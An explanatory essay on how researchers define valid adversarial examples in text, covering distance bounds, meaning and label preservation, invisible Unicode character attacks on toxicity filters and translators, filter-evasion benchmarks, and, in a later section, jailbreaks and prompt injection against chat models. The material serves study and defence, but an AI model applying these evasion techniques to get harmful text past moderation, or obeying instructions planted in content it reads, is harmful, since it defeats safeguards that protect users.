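# What counts as a valid adversarial example in text

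## Why the definition used for images does not carry over to text

An adversarial example is an input that someone makes or selects to cause an error in a machine-learning model. Most research concerns classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph, or "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and a good one labels most new inputs of the same sort correctly. It mislabels adversarial examples, though people often find them easy to label. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes an attacker who rewords an offensive message, without changing its meaning, until an automatic filter classifies it as harmless.

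The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where researchers early on added the condition that the adversarial image must differ from an ordinary one by a change too small to see. Researchers working on text kept the term but had to drop this condition, because readers can see a changed word. They now use several different conditions in its place, so a text can count as an adversarial example under one and not under another.

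### The distance bound for images

The term "adversarial example" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change to each correctly classified photograph that would make a neural network give it a wrong label they had chosen. In one set, the network labeled every altered image "ostrich", and the researchers magnified the changes tenfold to display them.

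To a computer, an image is a long list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Write x for the original input, x' for the altered one and f(x) for the label that the model returns. Write O(x) for the correct label, meaning the one that competent human judges would give. The usual image definition, which Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out in roughly this notation, starts from an input that the model gets right, so that f(x) = O(x). The altered version must then satisfy

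f(x') ≠ f(x) and ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε.

That is, the model's answer changes even though the distance between the two inputs is at most ε (epsilon), a small number fixed in advance. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule that reduces all the differences between two lists of numbers to a single number. Researchers mostly use l_p norms. The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, l_2 is the straight-line distance, and l_0 is the number of pixels that differ. All the images within ε of x form an "l_p ball" around it.

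Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with an ε of only 0.007 under the l_∞ norm, which matches the smallest step in brightness that an 8-bit image file can record. The picture showed a panda, but the classifier labelled the altered version "gibbon" with high confidence, as OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recounts. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still begins with a panda and a very small ‖x − x'‖.

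For images, keeping the change within a small enough bound ε ensured that nobody could see it, that the picture still showed the same thing, and that the correct label stayed the same. A different answer from the model therefore had to be a mistake.

The inequality does not include O, so it is only an assumption that the label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues write this assumption separately, as O(x') = O(x). Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) adopt it explicitly in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, where they count an altered image as misclassified whenever the model's answer differs from the label that people gave the original. This means nobody has to look at the altered images to mark the model's answers. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow argued that the purpose of the bound is to let researchers copy labels from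 known points to nearby unknown ones, and that ε should be as large as possible without changing the class. He called it a misconception that the changes are small in order to be imperceptible. Early experiments partly support him. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues let every pixel move by a quarter of the range from no ink to full ink, on the grounds that people can still read such digits easily, and a simple classifier got 99.9% of them wrong.

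Even for images, a small change to an input can change its correct label. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. When they altered digits by hand, with no pixel moving by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, human judges changed their label for 88% of them. Avoiding this problem would require a distance that always places inputs with the same label as x closer to x than inputs with a different label. Building such a distance is as hard as solving the task itself, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example. The same argument applies to sentences, so a perfect distance between them is not a realistic hope either.

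### What changes when the input is text

A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, but no equally small change turns "film" into another word. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes two difficulties that result. First, there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two words or two sentences. Second, adversarial examples are harder to search for in text. An attacker working on images can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error fastest, and then take a small step in that direction. With text, the attacker has to replace whole characters or words and test the result.

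*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) states that in language "all changes are perceptible". The documentation for TextAttack, a software library for running attacks on language models, makes the same point in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, which says that two texts cannot be truly indistinguishable unless they are the same text. This is true of the letters and words that appear on a page, but computer text can also contain characters that a screen does not display.

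A small change can also reverse the meaning of a text. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of deleting a negation. Removing "not" from a review of perhaps two hundred words may reverse its verdict, whereas changing single pixels in a picture of a cat does not turn it into a picture of another animal. So a limit on the number of changed words, which looks like the nearest equivalent of the l_0 norm, does not guarantee that a text keeps its meaning or its label.

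Much of the research on text uses two tasks, sentiment classification and natural language inference. Sentiment classification sorts texts by the attitude they express, most often film reviews into positive and negative. Natural language inference labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as "entailment" if the hypothesis is true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is false, and "neutral" if the premise leaves the matter open. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a model that correctly found entailment between the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line". When they replaced "runner" in the hypothesis with "racer", the model returned "contradiction".

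They also altered film reviews and asked 20 volunteers to judge them. The volunteers' judgements of sentiment matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The same volunteers compared each altered review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and their average rating was 2.23. The researchers considered this difference small, but 2.23 is not far below the scale's midpoint of 2.5. Under the image bound, an unchanged label and close similarity go together, but readers can evidently agree about the label of two texts that they do not find especially alike.

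### Distances between sentences

The nearest thing that text has to the image bound comes from embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a program assigns to a word after processing a large body of text. Words that occur in similar surroundings receive similar lists, so one can treat each word as a point in space and look for its neighbours. A sentence embedding does the same for a whole sentence. The standard way to compare two embeddings p and q is cosine similarity:

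cos(p, q) = (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖),

where ‖p‖ is the length of p under the l_2 norm. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96.

An attacker cannot simply shift a word's embedding a little, as one would shift a pixel, because the new point will usually not belong to any word. The attacker can instead try real words and keep only the versions of the text whose embedding stays close to the original's. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, write this condition as 1 − cos(h, h') ≤ ε, where h and h' are the embeddings of the original and altered sentences. Many papers state the same condition as a similarity threshold, a minimum score the altered text must reach.

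The formula resembles the image bound, but it guarantees less. A reader can see the replaced word at any value of ε. Whether the meaning survives depends on how well the embedding captures meaning. Opposites are a known weakness, since "good" and "bad" appear in much the same sentences. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a common fix, which is to use word embeddings adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020), Morris replaced several words of a sentence with their antonyms and still found results that the similarity models scored as close to the original. He found these less often than texts that fooled the classifiers, so the similarity check is imperfect but not useless.

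Research on text still uses the word "imperceptible", but in a different sense. Raina and Gales use it for a limit on the change in meaning, and Morris observed that the field had no consensus on what it meant. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) present an attack that swaps words for synonyms, and write that adversarial texts must by definition be "imperceptible to humans". They calculate the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings, the share of words changed and two estimates of fluency, none of which measures whether a person would notice the swap.

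Other recent work has dropped the preference for small changes. *perturber* (2026) describes a service that rewords texts while keeping their meaning. Its evaluation used a language model to judge whether 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning, and separately measured edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Although a large edit distance would count against the system under the image definition, it counts in the system's favour here because a verdict of "same meaning" on two nearly identical texts would prove very little.

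### The rival tests

For text, four tests each serve part of the purpose of the image bound. Imperceptibility requires that a reader be unable to tell the altered text from the original. Meaning preservation requires that the two texts mean the same thing. Label preservation requires only that they have the same correct label, O(x') = O(x). Non-suspicion requires that a reader who sees only the altered text have no reason to suspect tampering.

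Researchers combine these tests in different ways (some add correct grammar) and use the word "valid" inconsistently. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an example valid if it keeps its class label, and treats readers' suspicion separately, under naturalness. For Morris, a valid example fools the model and meets whatever constraint the attack imposes, which in practice is usually that the meaning stays the same.

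A broader definition drops all four tests and doesn't require an original text. OpenAI defines adversarial examples as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted this wording in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* because it emphasizes the attacker rather than any special property of the input. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, also prefers the broad definition. His example is a photograph of an apple inside a mesh bag, which he took because he expected the odd setting to fool a classifier. He adds that the attacker only has to intend the mistake, because if success were part of the definition, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100%.

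The broad definition is hard to apply in practice. To check whether the model made a mistake, f(x') ≠ O(x'), someone has to determine the correct label O(x') for an input that nobody has labelled. Tramèr and colleagues give this as the reason researchers restricted themselves to small changes.

Some of the tests imply others. If a reader cannot tell x' from x, for that reader the two have the same meaning and label, and x' is no more suspicious than x. An imperceptible change therefore passes the other three tests too, provided that the original did not look suspicious. A change that preserves meaning also preserves the label in most tasks but not all. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but may change its correct label.

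Preserving the label does even less to ensure that the meaning is preserved. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" and the hypothesis "we should have some outdoor activities". Changing "great" to "bad" alters the meaning of the premise, but the label remains entailment because the hypothesis depends only on the second half of the premise. Non-suspicion is separate from both meaning and label because it involves no comparison with the original, so a fluent review that reverses the original's verdict arouses no suspicion.

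Of the four, label preservation is the most closely tied to the idea of an error. Suppose the model was right about the original, f(x) = O(x), and gives a different answer for the altered text. The new answer is wrong if the correct label has stayed the same, but it may be right if the correct label has changed. In a task with only two labels, it must then be right, because only one other answer is available. Counting every changed answer as a successful attack therefore includes cases in which the model answered correctly. The model can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct label changes. Chen and colleagues call an unwarranted change of answer "fickle" and an unwarranted lack of change "obstinate".

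### One review, five alterations

Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels the one-line review "A brilliant film from start to finish" as positive. The table shows five altered versions of the review, and the last column gives the answer that would be an error for each.

| Altered text | Imperceptible? | Same meaning? | Same correct label? | Unsuspicious? | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
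| Typo: "A briliant film from start to finish" | No, though a hasty reader may miss it | Yes | Yes | Usually | Negative |
| Synonym: "A superb film from start to finish" | No | Yes, or nearly | Yes | Yes | Negative |
| Antonym: "A dreadful film from start to finish" | No | No | No | Yes | Positive |
| Added sentence: "A brilliant film from start to finish. The cinema is opposite the station." | No | Not strictly, since it says something more | Yes | Mostly | Negative |
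| Word salad: "Under teapot of seventeen quickly the" | No | No | No, it has none | No | Open to dispute |

All five could count under the broad definition if somebody wrote them to cause a mistake, but none would count if the change had to be strictly imperceptible. Even the synonym, which looks like the safest case, depends on the word and the context. Chen and colleagues point out that "race" and "competition" can be synonyms, but "the whole competition of human kind" does not mean the same as "the whole race of human kind".

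The tests differ most on the added sentence. It does not change the verdict on the film, so an attack that uses it is valid if only the label must stay the same, but invalid if the meaning must stay strictly the same. With the antonym, "negative" becomes the correct answer, so a model is wrong only if it still answers "positive".

Competent readers would decline to label word salad. Tramèr and colleagues allow for such inputs by letting the oracle O return a "garbage" value instead of a label. An ordinary sentiment classifier must return "positive" or "negative" for any string of words, so whether a confident "positive" is a mistake depends on whether one thinks the model should have been able to refuse.

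## Invisible characters and visible disguises: does a change have to go unnoticed?

One way of altering text is literally invisible, as the image standard requires. A computer stores text as a sequence of numeric codes, which a program turns into shapes on a screen, and different sequences can produce the same shapes. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) altered the codes of sentences without changing how the sentences looked. Language-processing software works from the codes, so its input changed.

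### Texts that differ only in their codes

Boucher and colleagues count a change as imperceptible if software that follows the published display standards shows the altered text exactly as it shows the original. They also count small visible differences that an average reader using common fonts would not notice. They add that a limit on the pixel differences between the two displayed texts could replace the human reader. This would be the bound used for images, ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, applied to pictures of the text.

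Unicode, the standard that nearly all computers use for text, allows such changes because it has to serve many writing systems. In 2021 it contained 143,859 characters. Some take up no space on the screen, some look the same as a character from another alphabet, and others are control codes that can change the direction of the writing or delete a neighbouring character. Boucher and colleagues tested these four kinds of change separately, making at most five changes to each text in the main experiments. A search program generated altered versions, submitted them to the system under attack and kept those that damaged its output most. The program had access only to the system's output.

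They attacked five open-source models and three commercial ones, from companies including Google, Microsoft and IBM. The tasks were translation, toxic comment detection, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and named entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Every system was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change. One detector rated the sentence "You are a coward and a fool" 96.8% toxic, but rated an altered version that looks the same on the screen only 8.2% toxic. A translation system changed the account number from 1234 to 4321 when it translated an instruction to send money into French.

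The larger tests showed the same pattern. Three kinds of change reduced the performance of IBM's toxic-comment classifier by up to 75%. In natural language inference, a single change greatly reduced accuracy. When the researchers aimed for one particular label, five changes produced it in up to 80.0% of attempts. The result was almost the same (79.6%) when the search program could read only the model's final label and not its probabilities. However, the researchers aimed for each of the three labels in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded with no change at all.

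Since a reader sees the same sentence both times, researchers can copy the correct label from the original, as they do for images. In another experiment, Boucher and colleagues looked for invisible changes that slow a model down, and they at least doubled the processing time. The definition fits this experiment less well, because a late answer is not an error if it is correct.

### Is it the model that fails?

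One can object that these attacks exploit careless handling of input rather than a weakness in the model's grasp of language. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into words or parts of words and looks each piece up in a fixed list. Pieces missing from the list become a placeholder for "unknown" or break into fragments. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which applied the method to systems that check claims against evidence, concluded that it mainly breaks this step. The changes often fell on names and main verbs, the words that matter most to a claim. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of invisible characters, also traced the damage to the stage that prepares text for the model. The model then has to label a sentence with words missing, and a person who saw only "You are a ___ and a ___" could not tell whether it was an insult either.

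Some of the results in *Bad Characters* support this objection. Invisible characters had no effect on the IBM classifier, the named-entity model or the sentiment model, probably because their tokenizers ignored such characters or because the training data already contained them. But they did disrupt ordinary search engines. A Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, and a query that looked identical but contained 250 invisible characters returned none. Boucher, Pajola and colleagues later attacked Google, Bing and an open-source search engine in the same way in *Boosting Big Brother*. Matching a query's characters against an index doesn't require understanding language, so failing at it cannot show a lack of understanding.

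Boucher and colleagues accept much of this, and conclude that language systems should clean their input as carefully as other software does. Their most general defence turns each text into a picture, reads the picture with optical character recognition (OCR) and passes the result to the model. On altered sentences from the translation experiment, it stopped three of the four kinds of change completely and most cases of the fourth, look-alike characters. But it also lowered the translation score for ordinary sentences by 6.2%, because OCR sometimes misreads clean text.

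Narrower remedies also have difficulties. A system can often discard invisible characters, but some applications need them. Text-direction codes, for example, have a legitimate use when an Arabic newspaper quotes an English phrase. Before a system can neutralise look-alikes, someone has to decide which of Unicode's many thousands of characters count as versions of the same letter.

The OCR defence worked without any retraining of the translation model, which suggests that the objection is right about the cause. The altered texts may still be adversarial examples. The definition requires an input that makes a system err, and anyone who posts a message on a platform is dealing with the tokenizer and the model together. *Fall of Giants* recounts that in late 2018 a security team found phishing emails that used invisible characters to get malicious links past Microsoft's protections for Office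 365. The recipients had no reason to care which component had failed. But a high success rate with invisible characters is evidence about a system's input handling, and researchers can learn little from it about how well a model copes with meaning. The rates are also for systems from 2021.

### Five situations an attacker may be in

Plenty of abuse and spam is visibly disguised, although Raina and Gales call it "necessary" for adversarial attacks to be imperceptible, in text as in images. When a sender misspells an insult on purpose, anyone can see the misspelling and still read the insult. The sender succeeds if the filter lets the message through.

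Gilmer and colleagues therefore start from the attacker's needs. They distinguish five situations by whether the attacker must begin with a given input and what constraints the finished input must meet.

| Situation | Starting point | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input | Nobody can detect the change | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given input | The content stays the same, however visible the change | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
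| Non-suspicious | The attacker's choice | A person would take the input for a real one | A disguise that satisfies security guards |
| Content-constrained | The attacker's choice | The input carries a certain payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained | The attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the boxing example, somebody streams a pay-per-view match to people who have not paid, and an automated system compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast to shut down copies. The pirate has to preserve the content because viewers want to see this match. The picture can look altered, though, because people watching for free will put up with odd cropping or a large border. Real pirates make such changes, and some film a television screen.

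The viewers in this case are on the attacker's side. In a variant, someone tries to get compromising pictures of another person past a filter and post them, and the viewers are neutral third parties. The attacker has to worry about looking suspicious only in the disguise example, where the guards are opponents. How visible a change may be thus depends on who will see the input and what they want. The idea of a change hardly applies to spam, since a spammer can write a new message from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement.

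In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reported that they had looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with an indistinguishable change, and had found no compelling case. They granted that a less noticeable attack may stay in use for longer and be easier to deny. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change can try a visible one or start with a different input. They also found several examples from the literature implausible. Researchers had often motivated their work with subtly altered stop signs that would confuse self-driving cars, but knocking the sign over is easier and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

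Boucher and colleagues later described two scenarios that can be used to test this claim. In the first, a government wants to spread incitement in a language that a social network's moderators cannot read, so it disrupts the translation software and toxicity detectors they rely on. Visible misspellings might work just as well here, because the moderators would not recognise them. In the second, a company hides bad news in its financial filings from the specialist search engines that stock analysts use. This comes closer to requiring invisibility, since analysts who read the filing would wonder about strange spellings. But they have no earlier version to compare it with, so the filing only has to look normal, which is the test of non-suspicion. Invisible characters are one way to pass that test.

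The choice between these situations affects which defences seem to work. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which was built to withstand small changes to the pixels, by making large changes to the background that left the digit legible. The defended model failed on all of these images. They also point out that an attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed made this attack easier by raising the error rate on unaltered inputs.

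Small changes may still deserve study because they also occur without an attacker. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, agree that security researchers have overemphasised them, and ask why a change should be hard for people to see when in most cases nobody supervises the model. But they want models to be robust, meaning that slight deviations, such as those caused by a worn sensor or a small shift in sales data, should not change the output drastically. The closest equivalent in text is the accidental typo, which readers can see.

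### Judging attacks by what attackers want

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) apply similar reasoning to text. They separate four uses of adversarial texts that researchers tend to mix. Security research looks for exploitable weaknesses. Evaluation measures how a model copes with unfamiliar input, and explanation examines how it reaches its decisions. Data augmentation adds adversarial texts to the training data to improve the model, and here small changes make sense because training needs good examples. They object that many researchers announced security problems after testing only sentiment classification and natural language inference, under rules that suited some other purpose.

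For security, Chen, Gao and colleagues put first fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning, and doing both with little computation and few queries. Small changes and good grammar come second. They also assume that the attacker learns only whether a message has passed, whereas many published attacks need the model's confidence scores or internal gradients. In one of their examples, an earlier method swaps words for supposed synonyms in a vulgar sentence about a toaster. It replaces "toaster" with "wassailer" and "place" with "topographic", which leaves a sentence that few abusive users would want to post.

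They then assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets for five tasks that real attackers might care about:

- misinformation, which means telling satire, hoaxes and propaganda from trusted news
- disinformation, in the form of fake or unverified product reviews
- toxic comments
- spam
- sensitive information in company documents

Every test targeted BERT, a widely used language model from Google, with a separate version trained for each dataset. These versions correctly classified between 92.1% and 99.7% of the unaltered texts.

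They wrote a program called ROCKET to imitate ordinary users who try to get past a filter. It applies a few crude spelling changes and irrelevant additions, which they drew from real users' messages, practitioners' experience, earlier papers and their own intuition. They compared it with five published attacks. The strongest of these was BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacement words. The table gives each method's attack success rate (the share of correctly classified texts for which it found a version that the model misclassified) and the average number of queries it sent to the model.

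| Task and dataset | BERT-Attack: success | Queries | ROCKET: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (LUN) | 7.0% | 3,967 | 7.2% | 300 |
| Misinformation (SATNews) | 30.6% | 5,102 | 4.4% | 324 |
| Disinformation (Amazon-LB) | 43.0% | 1,625 | 38.7% | 219 |
| Disinformation (CGFake) | 94.6% | 401 | 97.2% | 37 |
| Toxic comments (HSOL) | 56.8% | 139 | 72.4% | 19 |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw2018) | 40.4% | 451 | 64.2% | 79 |
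| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 2.2% | 4,336 | 1.1% | 60 |
| Spam (Enron) | 1.4% | 2,955 | 6.5% | 57 |
| Sensitive information (EDENCE) | 90.3% | 141 | 84.5% | 21 |
| Sensitive information (FAS) | 92.4% | 306 | 82.0% | 53 |

ROCKET and BERT-Attack each succeeded more often than the other on half the datasets. Among all the methods compared, ROCKET came first on four datasets, BERT-Attack on five, and DeepWordBug, an older attack that alters single characters, on one. ROCKET and BERT-Attack differed much more clearly in queries. BERT-Attack needed more than five times as many as ROCKET on every dataset, though DeepWordBug sometimes needed fewer than ROCKET. A real platform might well notice an account that submits thousands of versions of one message.

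The clearest advantage appeared when people rated, on a scale up to 2, whether the altered texts still carried their harmful meaning. For toxic comments, ROCKET scored 1.98 and BERT-Attack 0.35. BERT-Attack fooled the model on more than half of the HSOL comments, but mostly by changing them so much that they no longer worked as abuse. Some of the model's answers may therefore have been correct, since a detector should pass a harmless sentence. For disinformation, DeepWordBug scored 2.00, ROCKET 1.78 and BERT-Attack 0.45. Visible changes to spelling thus preserved meaning better than whole-word substitutions, although the substitutions look more like ordinary text.

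The experiment used only one target model, and the same team designed the benchmark, the order of priorities and the method that did well on both. The spam results are also hard to interpret. Nearly every attack failed, and the team suggests that this was because of the strict rules about access and the distinctive features of the spam tasks. Another reason may be that Advbench gives the attacker an existing message to alter, which is the content-preserving situation, whereas a spammer can write a new one. Low success rates under these rules therefore do not show that spam filters are hard to beat.

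### When the text has to persuade

The case for ignoring appearances is strongest for abuse. An insult works if its target can read it, and strange spelling does not make it less insulting. But a fake product review has to convince shoppers that a satisfied customer wrote it. Chen, Gao and colleagues concede that spam and fake news get more of the response the attacker wants if they are fluent and look natural. They still rank naturalness second when an attacker has to trade one goal against another.

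That ranking seems too uniform for their own benchmark. Three of the five tasks (misinformation, disinformation and spam) involve texts that usually have to win a reader's trust, or at least a click. A message that passes the filter but looks garbled to every reader has failed. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, this reader is more like the guard at the gate than the viewer of a pirated boxing match. Avoiding suspicion becomes part of the attacker's main goal, and surveys have measured how suspicious readers find texts with swapped words. Persuasion still doesn't require an imperceptible change, because a shopper reading a review never sees an earlier draft to compare it with.

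For abuse, the question is whether readers can make out the message. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 370 participants, using harmful sentences placed inside harmless text in altered typography. In the first round, 120 people compared pairs of passages and chose the one whose harmful content was easier to recognise. Their choices reduced 108 layouts to 21. In the second round, 250 people looked at single passages on their phones, reported whether they recognised anything harmful and typed out the words they had found. The researchers checked these answers by hand because some people who reported full recognition had copied only a word or two. At least 80% of readers recognised the harmful content in ten of the layouts, and 92% did in the top-ranked one.

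Those percentages come from the most legible disguises in a large set, and from readers who knew what to look for. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their warning about harmful language may have made participants more alert than usual. Someone scrolling through a page of reviews would probably miss more of the disguises. Guessing cannot explain the high recognition rates, because two further groups of 122 and 125 people, given the same warning but only harmless passages, reported harmful content in only about 3% of their judgements.

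### Chat models: no original and no single correct answer

All the cases so far involve a system with a definite job, and most start from a text that somebody has altered. Chat models, large language models that answer in free text, often have no definite job, and attacks on them often don't start by altering a text. Researchers who attack these models mostly study jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones.

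They explain why there is no original by returning to the purpose of the image bound. A classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so researchers had to limit the change to keep that answer the same. A chat model should not produce certain content whatever the input is, so an attacker doesn't have to preserve anything in the input, and limiting the distance from some starting text would serve no purpose. Most jailbreaks are unconstrained inputs in the sense of Gilmer and colleagues.

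Removing every condition, however, lets in cases that nobody wants to count. Rando and colleagues consider the rule that any input leading to harmful content is a valid attack. Asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the user typed in would then qualify, although the user learns nothing new and the request exposes no new weakness in the model. They conclude that there is no universal standard for which inputs are valid.

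The correct label is as much of a problem as the missing original. For a film review, O(x) is "positive" or "negative", and competent readers mostly agree. For a chat model, someone has to decide whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues note that this is difficult even for people unless they are experts, for instance when judging whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. Researchers often use a second language model to decide, which introduces its own errors. Many of these automatic judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters replies much as the judge does can score nearly perfectly and still let through whatever the judge misses.

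Some researchers think the problem is simpler for chat models, which only have to avoid certain outputs in every context, while an image classifier has to answer "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole and never for pictures of cats. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms. A user can split a harmful request into individually innocent questions, so that no single answer is clearly the error.

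Some attacks on chat models have a clear test of success. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page, to make it do something its user did not ask for. If the aim is to have the model send an unauthorised email, one can check whether it sent the email. The error is as definite as a wrong label, even though the input is unrestricted and there is no original text to compare it with.

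Researchers could also restore a limit artificially, for example by allowing an attacker to add only a fixed-length prefix to a request. Rando and colleagues favour such narrow, well-defined problems for work that aims at scientific understanding, and they regard the image bound as one of them. For work on real-world security they would accept a vaguer standard, because an attack that causes clear and immediate harm is worth reporting even if nobody can define "harmful" precisely.

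## Altered sentences in machine translation: measuring meaning on both sides

Like a classifier, a translation system has a definite task, and attacks on it usually start from an original sentence, but like a chat model, it has no list of labels to choose from. A sentence has many correct translations, and almost any change to it will alter the output somewhat, so a changed output is not in itself an error. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, therefore proposed a test in which an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the output.

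Michel and colleagues show why the source side matters with an attack that changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". A good translation of the new sentence will differ sharply from a good translation of the old one. Anyone who measures only the change in the output will count the attack as a success, even though the system translated the new sentence correctly. According to Michel and colleagues, most earlier attacks on translation systems had this flaw.

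With film reviews, researchers could often ignore a change in meaning as long as the verdict stayed the same. But in translation, if O(x) is the set of good translations of x, two sentences have the same O only if they mean the same thing, so preserving the label is nearly the same as preserving the meaning.

### The score S

Let y be a reference translation of the original sentence by a human translator, and let f(x) and f(x') be the system's translations of the original and altered sentences. Let sim be any measure of similarity in meaning that runs from 0 to 1. Michel and colleagues define

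s_src = sim(x, x')

d_tgt = [sim(y, f(x)) − sim(y, f(x'))] / sim(y, f(x))

S = s_src + d_tgt

Here s_src is the share of the source meaning that survives the attack, and d_tgt is the share of the translation's quality that the attack removes. If the translation scores 0.60 before the attack and 0.45 after it, d_tgt is 0.25. If the altered sentence gets an equal or better translation, d_tgt is 0. The loss is relative because easier language pairs start with higher scores and can lose more points.

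S exceeds 1 exactly when d_tgt is greater than 1 − s_src, meaning that the output has lost more than the input. An unaltered sentence has s_src = 1 and d_tgt = 0, so it scores 1. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts and using S only when a single number is necessary. S alone doesn't show how much of the source meaning was lost, and an attack that ruins half of it still passes if it removes 60% of the output's quality.

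For sim, the best available standard is human judgement. Michel and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of sentences on this scale:

- 0: the two sentences mean entirely different things, or one of them makes no sense
- 1: they share a topic but not a meaning
- 2: they disagree on some of the main facts
- 3: they agree on the main facts but not on the details
- 4: they say much the same thing, but some of the wording is unnatural
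- 5: they say much the same thing, and both are correctly written

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so the main experiments used an automatic substitute called chrF. It ignores spaces and compares all the runs of one to six characters in two texts. Precision (P) is the share of the new text's runs that also occur in the reference text, and recall (R) is the share of the reference text's runs that occur in the new one. The version that Michel and colleagues used gives more weight to recall:

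chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

Because it works below the level of the word, chrF gives partial credit for a different ending, such as "translated" for "translate".

### Three ways of changing three words

The experiments covered translation into English from French, German and Czech. A program changed three words in each sentence, using the model's gradients to find the replacements that would harm the translation most. The unconstrained attack could use any word in the vocabulary, while the nearest-neighbour attack was limited to the ten words with the closest embeddings. The character-swap attack could only scramble letters inside a word, or repeat the last letter if that failed, and the result had to be a string outside the model's vocabulary. For "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the three attacks replaced "Pourquoi" with the French for "building", the French for "interrogate" and the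 typo "Puorquoi".

These are the average scores for French-to-English translation on a word-based LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a sentence one word at a time.

| Attack | Source similarity | Relative loss in output | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Character swap | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

The unconstrained attack damaged the output most, but under the two-sided test it did no better than leaving every sentence alone. The nearest-neighbour attack, which restricted the program to neighbouring words, preserved slightly more of the source but reduced the damage to the output by much more, so it came last. Only the character swaps counted as adversarial on average. Michel and colleagues tested twelve combinations of language and model, and the character swaps scored above 1 in all of them. The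 nearest-neighbour attack never did, and the unconstrained attack did once, at 1.005.

The winning attack, however, exploits a weakness similar to the one behind the invisible characters. The word-based models had a vocabulary of 40,000 words and treated every other string as the same "unknown" word. Character swaps reduced their output scores by 22% to 25%, compared with 17% to 20% for models that split words into smaller pieces.

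### Does chrF measure meaning?

To check the automatic measures, Michel and colleagues collected human ratings for 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations. Two people rated each pair, and a third settled any disagreements. The table shows the correlation between the ratings and each of three measures, where 1 is perfect agreement. BLEU counts matching words and phrases, and METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and related word forms.

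| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
| French sources, all attacks | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| Unconstrained only | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| Nearest neighbour only | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
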